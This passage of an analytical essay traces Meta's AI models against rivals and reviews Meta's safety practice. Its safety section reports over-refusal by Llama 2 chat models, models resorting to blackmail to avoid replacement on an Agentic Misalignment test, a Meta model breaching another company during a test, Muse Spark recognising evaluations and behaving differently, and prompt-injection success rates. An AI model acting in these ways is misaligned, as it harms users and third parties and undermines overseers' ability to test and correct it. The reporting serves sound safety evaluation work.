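| Competition mathematics | 73.8 | 64.5 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 51.1 | 41.4 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
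| Following precise instructions | 88.6 | 84.3 | 85.6 | 88.0 |

The Llama model beat GPT-4 on 14 of the 16 tests, tied on one and lost on one. It beat GPT-4o on nine and lost on seven, mostly by small margins. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was clearly better on the hard science questions. Meta chose the tests and ran its own model on them, but the model had some independent support from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous answers, where it soon reached third place overall.

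### The lag in 2023 and 2024

By publication date, the lags in this period were:

| Level | Rival | Meta | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense and general-knowledge questions | Chinchilla, March 2022 | LLaMA, February 2023 | 11 months |
| Exam questions and school arithmetic, roughly | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | Llama 2, July 2023 | Under 8 months |
| A wide range of tasks | GPT-4, March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 16 months |
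| A wide range of tasks, if a rough tie counts | GPT-4o, May 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 10 weeks |

The 16-month lag behind GPT-4 is the most useful figure, because it covers general ability and the match is convincing. It is seven months shorter than the lag behind GPT-3. But it is based on publication dates, which understate how far behind Meta was. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before work on LLaMA had properly started, and Meta's 405-billion-parameter model was still in training in April 2024. Measured from the end of training, the lag was at least 20 months.

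The ten-week figure needs more caution because GPT-4o was cheaper and faster than GPT-4 but not dramatically more capable on these tests. Meta caught up partly because the frontier had moved slowly for a year. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It was far better at difficult mathematics and science, and Meta didn't match it that year.

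### What Meta borrowed and what it added

Llama combined ideas from many places. The last column of this table shows whether each idea came from a lab with a founder who feared AGI, which is what matters for the argument from FAIR.

| Method or evidence | Where Meta got it | Such a lab? |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer | Google, 2017 | No |
| Evidence that a very large language model is broadly useful | OpenAI's GPT-3, 2020 | Yes |
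| Scaling laws | OpenAI, 2020 | Yes |
| More text for each parameter | DeepMind's Chinchilla, 2022 | Yes |
| Gated layers (SwiGLU) | Google, 2020, building on FAIR's own gate | No |
| Rotary embeddings, a way of encoding the order of tokens | A Chinese company, Zhuiyi Technology, 2021 | No |
| Tuning from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017; OpenAI's InstructGPT, 2022 | Yes |
| Some of the human preference data for Llama 2 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes |
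| Direct preference optimisation, a simpler kind of tuning, for Llama 3 | Stanford University, 2023 | No |
| Most of Llama 3's vocabulary of tokens | OpenAI | Yes |
| Proof that the public wanted a chatbot | OpenAI's ChatGPT, 2022 | Yes |

Two of these methods have especially close links to people worried about AGI. Dario Amodei and three of his nine coauthors on the scaling laws paper founded Anthropic with others the following year. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed tuning from human feedback partly as safety research, to teach machines goals that people find hard to write down. Amodei and Shane Legg both coauthored the 2017 paper on this method.

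Meta sometimes borrowed directly. Of the 128,000 tokens in Llama 3's vocabulary, 100,000 came from a list that OpenAI had published, and Meta added the remaining 28,000 for languages other than English. In English text, each token held an average of 3.94 characters, up from 3.17 in Llama 2, so the model could process about a quarter more text with the same computation.

Meta's own contribution was largest in data and engineering. FAIR had written the software that filtered LLaMA's Common Crawl text. For Llama 3, in 2024, Meta used smaller versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 FAIR model, to pick out good web pages, code and mathematics. The training ran on PyTorch and used FSDP to split the model across GPUs, and both tools came from Facebook. Meta also wrote communication software for a cluster of 24,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 developers attributed their gains mainly to scale and to better and more varied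 data, and said the design had changed little since Llama 2.

Meta's most original decision with LLaMA was to train small models on far more data than DeepMind recommended for their size. This made strong models cheap to run, though it was more a change of goal than a new method.

### Leading and following

On this evidence, the independence premise fails for 2023 and 2024. Meta used OpenAI's and DeepMind's results at nearly every stage, including in choosing what to build. All labs borrow, and OpenAI itself relied on Google's transformer and Facebook's PyTorch. But the argument that frontier AI didn't need founders worried about risk requires a lab that reached the frontier without their help, and Meta had that help.

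Meta as a whole became capable of building frontier models, but FAIR did not do so on its own. FAIR's LLaMA was well behind OpenAI's best model. Llama 3.1 405B, built by Meta's GenAI group, was near the frontier for the seven weeks between its release and that of OpenAI's o1-preview, and arguably somewhat longer.

Money, talent and compute explain more of Meta's later progress than its earlier progress. Money can't explain why the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA was better than OPT-175B, since LLaMA took a sixth of the GPU time to train. But Llama 3.1 405B took almost 50 times as much computation as Llama 2, and few companies could have paid for it. Meta's managers hadn't believed in scaling in 2020, but by the time of Llama 3.1 OpenAI had convinced them by showing that it worked.

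A follower's success is poor evidence that it could have led, because the leader has already shown that the attempt can succeed. Suppose a training run costs $80 million and a successful model would be worth $400 million. The run is worth attempting if the chance of success is better than 20%. A manager who thinks the chance is 5% will refuse, and one who thinks it is 90% will agree, even if they have the same money, staff and chips. GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised the odds for everyone who came later. Followers also had less need to find out for themselves which approaches fail.

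Following other labs still takes skill. Amazon was at least as rich as Meta and had its own cloud computing business, but had no comparable model in July 2024. By then Meta's researchers could also run careful scaling experiments of their own, so they may have been able to lead in a way that FAIR could not in 2020. Their failure to produce something like o1-preview before OpenAI is only weak evidence against this, because Google and Anthropic didn't do it either.

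## Meta's spending and hiring after Llama 4, and what they bought

Llama 4 was a fair test of how far Meta could get with money and GPUs. Mark Zuckerberg told investors in October 2024 that the models were training on a cluster of more than 100,000 H100s, over six times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. The results disappointed him, and he spent the following year hiring talent as well as buying GPUs.

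### Llama 4

On 5 April 2025 GenAI released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick. Both are mixtures of experts that use 17 billion parameters for each token. Meta gave the training data as about 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, so Maverick took roughly

C ≈ 6 × (1.7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.2 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 17 times as much. Meta was saving its biggest effort for a third model, Behemoth, which used 288 billion parameters per token and served as a teacher for Maverick. Meta postponed Behemoth after its leaders came to doubt that it was good enough, and never released it.

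Within days people were also arguing about the benchmarks. Meta had advertised a rating of 1417 for Maverick on the voting site Chatbot Arena, enough for second place. It mentioned only in small print that the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. When they added the downloadable version, it came 32nd. Ahmad Al-Dahle, the head of GenAI, denied a separate rumour that Meta had trained its models on the test questions.

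Shivalika Singh and colleagues then reported, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Testing many variants and publishing the best inflates a score even if nobody cheats. If all 27 were equally good, and chance gave their ratings a standard deviation of about 10 points, the highest would on average be about 20 points too high. Several of Singh's coauthors worked at Cohere, which competes with Meta, and the site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. But luck alone can't explain a drop from second place to 32nd, so the experimental version must have suited the voters much better than the released one did.

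Yann LeCun broadly confirmed this when he left. In a Financial Times interview, which The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises, he said that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He had quarrelled with Meta by then, and he said he'd had almost nothing to do with its language models since the first Llama, so he wasn't a close witness. But his description matches what happened on Chatbot Arena.

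LeCun blamed Llama 4's failure on product teams that ignored FAIR's new ideas in favour of safe, proven ones. This is only partly convincing, because Llama 4 was the first Llama to use a mixture of experts, a bigger design change than any in Llama 3, though other developers had already shown that it worked.

### Buying a new team

According to LeCun, Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and sidelined GenAI. Meta first paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, more than 25 times the roughly $500 million that Google had paid for DeepMind. Scale organises the people who write and rank training examples, and OpenAI had used its contractors for InstructGPT. Alexandr Wang, who joined Meta as part of the deal, had built a successful company but had never run a research lab. LeCun called him inexperienced in research but said "he learns fast, he knows what he doesn't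 know".

Zuckerberg also tried again to buy a whole lab. CNBC reported that he had approached Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by Ilya Sutskever, one of the two students in Geoffrey Hinton's company and later a founder of OpenAI. Sutskever refused, as Demis Hassabis had in 2013. Meta instead hired the start-up's chief executive, Daniel Gross, and Nat Friedman, a former head of the software site GitHub.

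On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, with Wang as chief AI officer. He recruited many of its researchers himself, some at his homes. Sam Altman claimed that Meta was offering OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating and that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. The New York Times reported packages of between $1 million and $100 million, and later one of about $250 million over four years for Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher. By comparison, Google had paid nearly $15 million per person for Hinton's company, already a startling price.

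These offers didn't always keep researchers at Meta. Wired reported in August that at least three had left the new division within weeks, two of them to return to OpenAI.

### FAIR's cuts and LeCun's new company

FAIR gained little from the spending. Meta's job cuts of October 2025 spared Wang's own group, TBD Lab, but included Yuandong Tian, who had built Darkforest and ELF OpenGo. Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". That is a sensible way to run one large project, but LeCun had run FAIR very differently, hiring good people and leaving them alone.

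LeCun confirmed in November that he was leaving. The reorganisation had made Wang his boss, and LeCun told the Financial Times that staying had become "politically difficult". He described the new recruits as "completely LLM-pilled", and thought some people at Meta wanted him to stop saying in public that language models were a dead end.

His new company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is a bet that he is right. It builds on V-JEPA, a version of his joint-embedding design that learns from video. The Decoder reported that he expected early "baby" systems within a year and full-scale ones a few years later. The company's chief executive is Alex LeBrun, who previously headed Nabla, the medical company whose tests LeCun cited in 2020 when he criticized GPT-3.

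### What Meta spent

Meta spent most of its money on data centres and chips rather than salaries. In October, Meta (2026) forecast capital spending of $135–145 billion for the year, after raising the bottom of the range from $130 billion.

| Period | Capital spending | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $39.2 billion | 24% |
| 2025 | $72.2 billion | 36% |
| July to September 2026 | $34.9 billion | 54% |
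| 2026, forecast | $135–145 billion | |

The third-quarter figure was nearly double the one a year earlier, as Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, pointed out. Meta's operations brought in $32.8 billion of cash that quarter, so its free cash flow, what remains after capital spending, was

32.79 − 34.91 = −$2.12 billion

Meta still had $82 billion in cash and securities. It also plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027, partly to help pay for AI. These would let Zuckerberg raise money while keeping control of the company. In 2020 nobody at Facebook who believed in scaling seems to have had the power to commit its computers to one model, but by 2026 Zuckerberg believed in it himself.

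These totals overstate what Meta spends on language models. The same data centres also run the systems that select posts and advertisements, and Meta said that returns from the new division would take longer than those from its core business. A single training run can be a very small share of these totals. Training Llama 3.1 405B would have cost about $80 million at rental prices, or 0.2% of Meta's capital spending in 2024. Spending on this scale pays for many experiments, failed training runs, and enough chips to serve a model to billions of people.

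### The Muse models

Muse Spark, the new division's first language model, came out on 8 April 2026, a year after Llama 4. *Life After Llama* ranked it fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent average of several difficult tests, and found it weaker at coding and tasks with many steps. Unlike Llama 4, Muse Spark was closed, though Meta published the weights of a version in October.

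Muse Spark was also Meta's first general-purpose model to reason at length before answering. It came out almost 19 months after OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, a longer lag than Meta had behind GPT-4.

At the launch, Meta said that its new methods could match Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. By the formula, a tenth is about 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3 took. Nobody outside the company can check the claim, and the figure for Maverick leaves out the computation used to train Behemoth, its teacher. If the claim is even roughly right, much of the improvement came from better training methods, and a large computing budget was not the main reason.

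The next models followed quickly. On 2 September Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 on the index, behind only Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall* (2026). Then came Muse Wonder and the stronger Muse Wonder Full on 12 October. Hindustan Times' *Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier* gives these scores, all from the same version of the index:

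| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 52 |

Muse Wonder Full's score of 56 on Artificial Analysis' index can't be compared directly with Muse Spark 1.3's earlier 62, because the tests changed in between. Claude Fable 5.1 scored above 62 in September but 53 in October. The index has since changed again. *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0, which has nine tests in four equally weighted groups, and a later Artificial Analysis page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, gives that model only 37. A reader who lined up 62, 56 and 37 would wrongly conclude that Meta's models were getting worse.

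Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so Meta reached a score of 56 twenty days after a rival had first passed that score, and it hadn't matched 58. Apart from its rough tie with GPT-4o in 2024, this was by far Meta's shortest lag on a broad measure, and this time the frontier was moving fast.

Results on the narrower tests are more mixed. Muse Wonder Full led on legal work, scoring 13.1 against 8.6 for its closest competitor, GPT-6 Astra, and led on financial research by a fraction of a point. On health questions it scored 62.3, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 65.6. It led on the Personal Superintelligence Index, but Meta devised that index.

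Meta attributes part of the gain to the model's size. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) compares scores on the kinds of task targeted in fine-tuning with scores on other kinds. At a given score on the targeted kinds, Muse Wonder Full did better on the others than Muse Spark 1.3's results would predict. Meta credits the larger base model (the model after pretraining), which it trained at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt. FAIR's comparison of OPT-175B with BlenderBot had pointed the same way in 2022.

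The newest model, Muse Ember, came out on 9 November. It is a small model for repetitive work, and Meta trained it with the help of Muse Wonder Full. According to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026), it scored 36 on the index, the same as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna scored 28. Meta estimates that Ember costs $0.14 per task on the index, about a seventeenth of the $2.39 for Muse Spark 1.3. Ember also scored within a point of the model that was Meta's best two months earlier, if both scores come from version 5.0 of the index, as the dates suggest.

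Zuckerberg called Muse Wonder "our first frontier model" in the October results. He had described Llama 3.1 405B as the first frontier-level open-source model in July 2024, so he may have raised his standard since then. Digital Trends' *Meta goes toe-to-toe with the big boys* remarked that nobody had considered Meta a true contender until a few months earlier.

### Where the new staff had learned their skills

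Zuckerberg's memo of 30 June 2025 named eleven new researchers and engineers and listed what each had done. Seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. The eleventh, Johan Schalkwyk, came from a voice start-up and had spent years at Google.

They brought experience that Meta had lacked. Trapit Bansal had helped develop OpenAI's o-series, the reasoning models that began with o1-preview. Jack Rae had led the Gopher project at DeepMind, worked on reasoning for Google's Gemini, and coauthored the Chinchilla paper, whose published results Meta had already used for LLaMA. Shengjia Zhao, who became the division's chief scientist in July, had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4.

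That July, the investor Deedy Das posted a larger list of 44 names, which he said came from a Meta employee. About 40% had come from OpenAI, 20% from DeepMind and 15% from Scale. Nobody confirmed the list, but it agrees fairly well with Zuckerberg's list of eleven.

This weakens the independence premise. The published papers that Meta had used for LLaMA leave out the failed experiments, the details of the data and the judgement about what to try next, and OpenAI published very little of its method for o1. The people who had done the work took that knowledge with them. Several of the people who worked on Meta's stack over the following fourteen months had built something similar elsewhere, although Meta describes that period as "rebuilding our stack from first principles".

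Skills had also moved the other way. Joel Pobar, the hire from Anthropic, had earlier worked at Facebook for about eleven years. Several of the OpenAI recruits had learned much of what they knew at universities or at Google, which had no founder who feared AGI. So one can't credit all their knowledge to the worried founders of their last employers. Their knowledge of reasoning models is the exception, because OpenAI released the first one.

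DeepSeek shows that hiring from the leading labs wasn't the only way to catch up. Its staff came largely from Chinese universities, and in January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, it released R1, which nearly matched o1. DeepSeek did have o1 as a target, and OpenAI accused it of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. But Meta's old team had the same target and much more hardware, so a lack of hires from the leading labs can't fully explain Meta's failure in April 2025.

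### Whether Meta was still the sceptical case

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter called *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems slowly improving themselves, and that "developing superintelligence is now in sight". He wanted to give everyone their own assistant, whereas he said rivals wanted to automate all valuable work centrally. He acknowledged that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, but didn't mention extinction.

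Zuckerberg now believed that AGI was near and that scaling would reach it, two of the three beliefs that people tend to conflate. He still doesn't seem to have been motivated by the third, that AGI is dangerous. He created the division because Llama 4 had disappointed him and rivals were ahead.

Wang is harder to classify. In March 2025, three months before he joined, he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks, the organiser of the 2023 statement on extinction, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. They compared superintelligence to nuclear weapons and discussed the loss of human control over it, so he had raised such concerns well before his warning of November 2026. Free Press Journal reports that he dates the decisive change to December 2024, when models began to do extremely well on a mathematics contest for high-school students and OpenAI announced o3,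 the successor to o1. He also thinks the scientific problems of making AI more capable are probably solved, which is nearly the opposite of LeCun's view.

Wang's fear may have little effect on what Meta builds. He said in posts quoted by TheWrap that he and Zuckerberg had delayed Muse's launch for months over safety. He added that Zuckerberg had called on all labs to use most of their computers to serve customers rather than to let AI improve itself. That position is cautious, but it also suits a company with more than three billion daily users that was still behind Anthropic.

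Under Wang, Meta's AI lab is therefore no longer led by people who dismiss AGI. It can still serve as an example of a frontier lab that nobody founded out of fear, because Zuckerberg decided to build it and funded it for commercial reasons. But anyone who cites the Muse models as evidence against Habryka has to accept that Wang, who is in charge of them, shares that fear.

### Two readings of the catch-up

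Someone who attributes progress in AI to money, talent and compute can read these eighteen months as a success. In April 2025 Meta had an embarrassing model. It spent heavily on people and chips, and by October 2026 it was ahead of OpenAI and Google on a respected index. Its recruits came from labs started by founders who feared AI, and they did good work at a company with other motives. On this reading, their skills no longer depended on those founders' fears, whatever the fears had once contributed.

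The other reading is that the new people explain Meta's improvement after Llama 4. In 2025 Meta already had the money, a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs and thousands of capable staff, and it used them to produce Llama 4. The obvious changes before Muse Spark were the new people and their conviction about language models, which LeCun noticed and disliked. Capital spending was rising too, so the effects of hiring and spending are hard to separate, but Meta's claim to need a tenth of the computation suggests that the new people mattered more.

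Both readings can be right, because they use "talent" differently. If talent includes experience gained at OpenAI and DeepMind, then money, talent and compute did take Meta to the frontier, but the company was not independent of those labs. If talent means only general ability, Meta had plenty before the hiring began, and it wasn't enough. Neither definition supports both of the advocate's premises for the same model.

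## Safety practice at a lab whose leaders doubted the risk

Alexandr Wang has warned that people could lose control of superintelligence, but he has run Meta's AI work only since June 2025. For most of the years before that, the company's most prominent scientist was Yann LeCun, who called such fears ridiculous. One might expect Meta to have neglected safety under LeCun and taken it seriously under Wang. The record is more mixed, partly because people use the word "safety" for four different things:

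1. Content and product harms, such as false medical advice or a chatbot that flirts with a child.
2. Cybersecurity of the model's surroundings, which means protecting the file of parameters, the servers, the test environments and any accounts the model can use. Outsiders may break in, and a model may break out.
3. Catastrophic misuse, in which someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, for instance, or to carry out a very large cyberattack.
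4. Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system.

LeCun's arguments were mostly about loss of control. Someone can think an AI takeover is science fiction and still care a great deal about what a chatbot tells children, so his beliefs needn't have affected all four equally.

### Llama 2 and the people who attacked it

Meta gave a detailed account of its safety testing when it released Llama 2 in July 2023. The testing before release included red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the faults. According to the Llama 2 paper, more than 350 people took part, including employees, contractors and people from outside firms. Some were specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud or civil rights.

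The developers measured γ, the number of successful attacks per person per hour. Over several rounds of attack and retraining, γ for the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 1.8 to 0.45, so the time an attacker needed for each success rose from about 33 minutes to about 2 hours 13 minutes. That is an improvement, though two hours isn't long for a determined person. Meta also tested whether the models could help someone produce nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and reported only marginal findings. So it was already doing some testing for catastrophic misuse in the month when Nick Clegg called its models "quite stupid".

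Llama 2's chat models were, if anything, too cautious. Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process, and the largest chat model refused 38% of them outright. Eight months before releasing Llama 2, Meta had withdrawn Galactica after public mockery, so fear of embarrassment probably explains this caution better than any opinion about AGI.

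In December 2023 Meta started Purple Llama, a collection of free safety tools. The best known, Llama Guard, is a small Llama 2 model that Meta fine-tuned on about 14,000 examples to check both the user's request and the chatbot's answer. It labels each as safe or as belonging to one of six categories of harm, such as violence or criminal planning. Another tool, CyberSecEval, tests models that write code. In Meta's tests of its own models and OpenAI's, the models on average suggested insecure code 30% of the time and complied with 53% of requests for help with a cyberattack. These tools are optional, because anyone with a model's open weights can leave out Llama Guard and remove the model's safety tuning.

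A month earlier Meta had broken up its Responsible AI team, which dated from 2019 and worked on problems such as bias. The Information reported that most of its members moved to GenAI, the product group, and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would go on working on responsible AI. That may be true, and people who work beside the developers can have more influence than a separate team, but they report to managers whose job is to release products. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved its team studying how to control superintelligence, so companies that doubt the danger aren't the only ones to break up safety teams.

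### What Meta allowed its chatbots to do

In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out what its chatbots could say. The rules permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", to produce false medical information, and to help users argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. According to Reuters, Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them.

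Reuters also reported that Mark Zuckerberg had complained in 2023 that safety restrictions were making the company's chatbots boring. That would be a natural reaction to a model that refuses harmless requests, such as how to stop a computer program. But Meta also has a commercial reason to prefer an entertaining chatbot to a careful one, because it earns its money from advertising, which depends on how much time people spend in its apps. In May 2025 NPR reported that Meta, which had mostly relied on people to review the risks of new products, planned to automate up to 90% of those reviews.

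These are ordinary harms, the kind sceptics often say people should worry about instead of superintelligence. None of this follows from LeCun's views about extinction.

### From Seoul to the Frontier AI Framework

In May 2024 Meta and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a government summit in Seoul. They promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework a week before it.

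Meta began with the disasters it wanted to prevent, then wrote threat scenarios describing how someone might use a model to cause them. In one, a model finds and exploits a flaw in popular software that a team of human experts would need a month or more to find. The scenarios in this version covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, but not loss of control.

Meta replaced it on 7 April 2026 with a second version, under a new name. It had changed what puts a model in each category of risk and what the company then does:

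| Risk | Version of February 2025 | Version of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta can't reduce the risk. Stop development. | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or release could uniquely enable one and Meta can't reduce the risk. Develop with mitigations. |
| High | The model helps significantly towards a scenario without enabling it. Do not release. | Release could substantially contribute to a scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
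| Moderate | The model gives no significant help. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute. Deploy. |

In the first version, Meta also limited access to a model rated critical to a small number of experts, and access to one rated high to a core research team. It promised to protect a critical model against theft only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and kept that qualification in the second version.

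Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* tightens some of the company's earlier rules and loosens others. The first version counted a model as dangerous if it "uniquely enables" an attack, meaning that it is the essential factor. The new version requires only that the model "substantially contributes", meaning that it is a material factor, so more models now count as dangerous. The first version also covered only disasters that nobody could cause with existing tools, which might have excluded anything that a rival's chatbot already made possible. The new version does not count general-purpose AI as an existing tool.

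Meta's 2026 rules replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations". The change is smaller than the wording suggests, because the old rules also let Meta release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate, and the new ones let it continue with a critical model only after it has put safeguards in place and checked that they work. The main loss is Meta's 2025 promise to pause development of a model that seemed to enable an attack while it investigated whether such a disaster was really possible.

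The second version also puts Wang, the chief AI officer, and a director of alignment and risk who works under him in charge of deciding whether to release a model. Wang is therefore responsible both for producing strong models and for deciding whether they are too dangerous to release.

### Loss of control and Muse Spark

Meta first included loss of control in the second version. It defines this as a situation in which people lose, and can't feasibly regain, the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system that could have a significant effect on the world. Meta watches for two earlier failures, losing the ability to test a model properly before release and losing the ability to monitor it afterwards, rather than trying to list everything such a system might do.

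Meta tests models in two stages. It first checks whether a model can, for example, consistently finish software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours, or carry out a hidden second task without doing the main one much worse. Meta then gives harder tests, such as research typical of one of its senior engineers, to a model that reaches such a checkpoint. Its example limits on bad behaviour for models that reach these checkpoints are a score of at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on Agentic Misalignment, which gives a model the chance to do something harmful, such as blackmail, to avoid being replaced.

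Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* has the first results under these rules. Muse Spark scored 89.1% on MASK, far above the minimum, and 47.7% on Agentic Misalignment, just inside the limit. On the latter test, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%, above Meta's limit. A limit that lets a model misbehave almost half the time is generous. Meta also published the limit only a day before releasing Muse Spark, when it probably already knew the score.

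The results for chemical and biological weapons are more reassuring. Meta couldn't rule out that Muse Spark would help someone make such weapons, so it rated the model's risk as high before safeguards. It then added refusals, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring of users, and lowered the rating to "moderate or lower". The finished system refused or safely answered 98.0% of the dangerous requests in a test called BioTIER, against 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.4% for GPT-5.4 and 59.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Meta ran these comparisons itself. It released Muse Spark as a closed model at first because it can't monitor how people use a model once they download the weights.

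Meta also asked outsiders to test the model. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, found that Muse Spark recognised tests as tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards. Meta investigated and found that recognising tests had changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous abilities. Meta deserves credit for publishing such an awkward result.

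Meta has kept publishing such reports. Its *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a version that coordinates several agents, covers only some of the original tests. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* includes sections on interviews with the model about its own training, which is unusual for a company whose former chief scientist thought language models were a dead end.

### A breach, and a delayed agent

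Muse Spark was weaker at hacking than its rivals, solving 65.4% of a standard set of hacking challenges, against 93.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. Irregular's *Assessing Meta’s Muse Spark Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes an outside evaluation that included multi-stage attacks. Meta reported that the model completed none of ten such scenarios, and it rated the model's cybersecurity risk "moderate or lower".

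In August 2026, however, it emerged that a Meta model had breached another company during a test. Either Meta's models had improved quickly since April, or breaking into a real company takes less skill than those scenarios required. In both cases the test environment was partly at fault, because a properly sealed one would have contained the model.

Muse Spark also had trouble resisting prompt injections, or hidden malicious instructions. In a test called AgentDojo, a single attempt succeeded 11.7% of the time with Muse Spark and 0.2% with Claude Opus 4.6. If an attacker can make ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

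1 − (1 − 0.117)¹⁰ ≈ 71%

for Muse Spark and about 2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta pointed out that most of these attacks required the model to have access to a user's other accounts, which its chatbot didn't have at the time.

On 15 September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its personal agent, Muse, by several months to work on safety and security. He was responding to Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had called three days earlier for the industry to slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he argued that companies face serious legal and financial consequences if their AI causes harm and that users will reject agents that don't do what they want, so a developer that neglects alignment will fall behind.

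Zuckerberg didn't say which faults had caused the delay, but the April results suggest a good reason for a delay. His argument works well for prompt injection, because a company whose agent lets strangers into customers' email will lose customers and face lawsuits. It works less well for harm to people who aren't customers, such as the company that Meta's model breached, or for human extinction, after which no court could award damages.

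### The Future of Life Institute's index

The most systematic comparison of the labs is the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents, news reports and a survey that Meta and four other companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded each company in the areas they knew about, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area and then averaged the six areas. An A is worth 4, a B 3 and so on, and the institute rounds scores down to a letter grade, so Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+.

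| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Meta, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | D+ |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D+ |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | D |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D- |
| Overall score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 1.10 |

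Meta's ranking in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has improved. Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard* reports that it came last of six companies in the first edition, in December 2024, with a score of 0.65. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) ranked it sixth of eight, and by summer 2026 it was fourth of nine with 1.32, the score OpenAI had received in the first edition. On this measure Meta was about nineteen months behind OpenAI, a lag similar to those in its language models. The comparison is rough, because the indicators and some of the reviewers have changed.

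Meta's grade for current harms fell between the last two editions. One reviewer called the company "notorious for kids' safety issues" and mentioned a $375 million jury finding against it. The institute had also added indicators for serious incidents and military work, which may explain part of the fall. On governance, reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They praised its threat modelling, but said it hadn't disclosed all its thresholds and that its board had no power over decisions to release models.

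The index is an imperfect measure of safety practice. It relies on what companies publish, so a secretive company with good safeguards can score badly. The institute is also not neutral. It organised a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its president, Max Tegmark, debated LeCun that year, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic, helped found it. The index's reviewers include Stuart Russell, who argued with LeCun in 2019 about the coffee robot. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. LeCun could fairly object that a grade for "existential safety" partly measures agreement with the institute.

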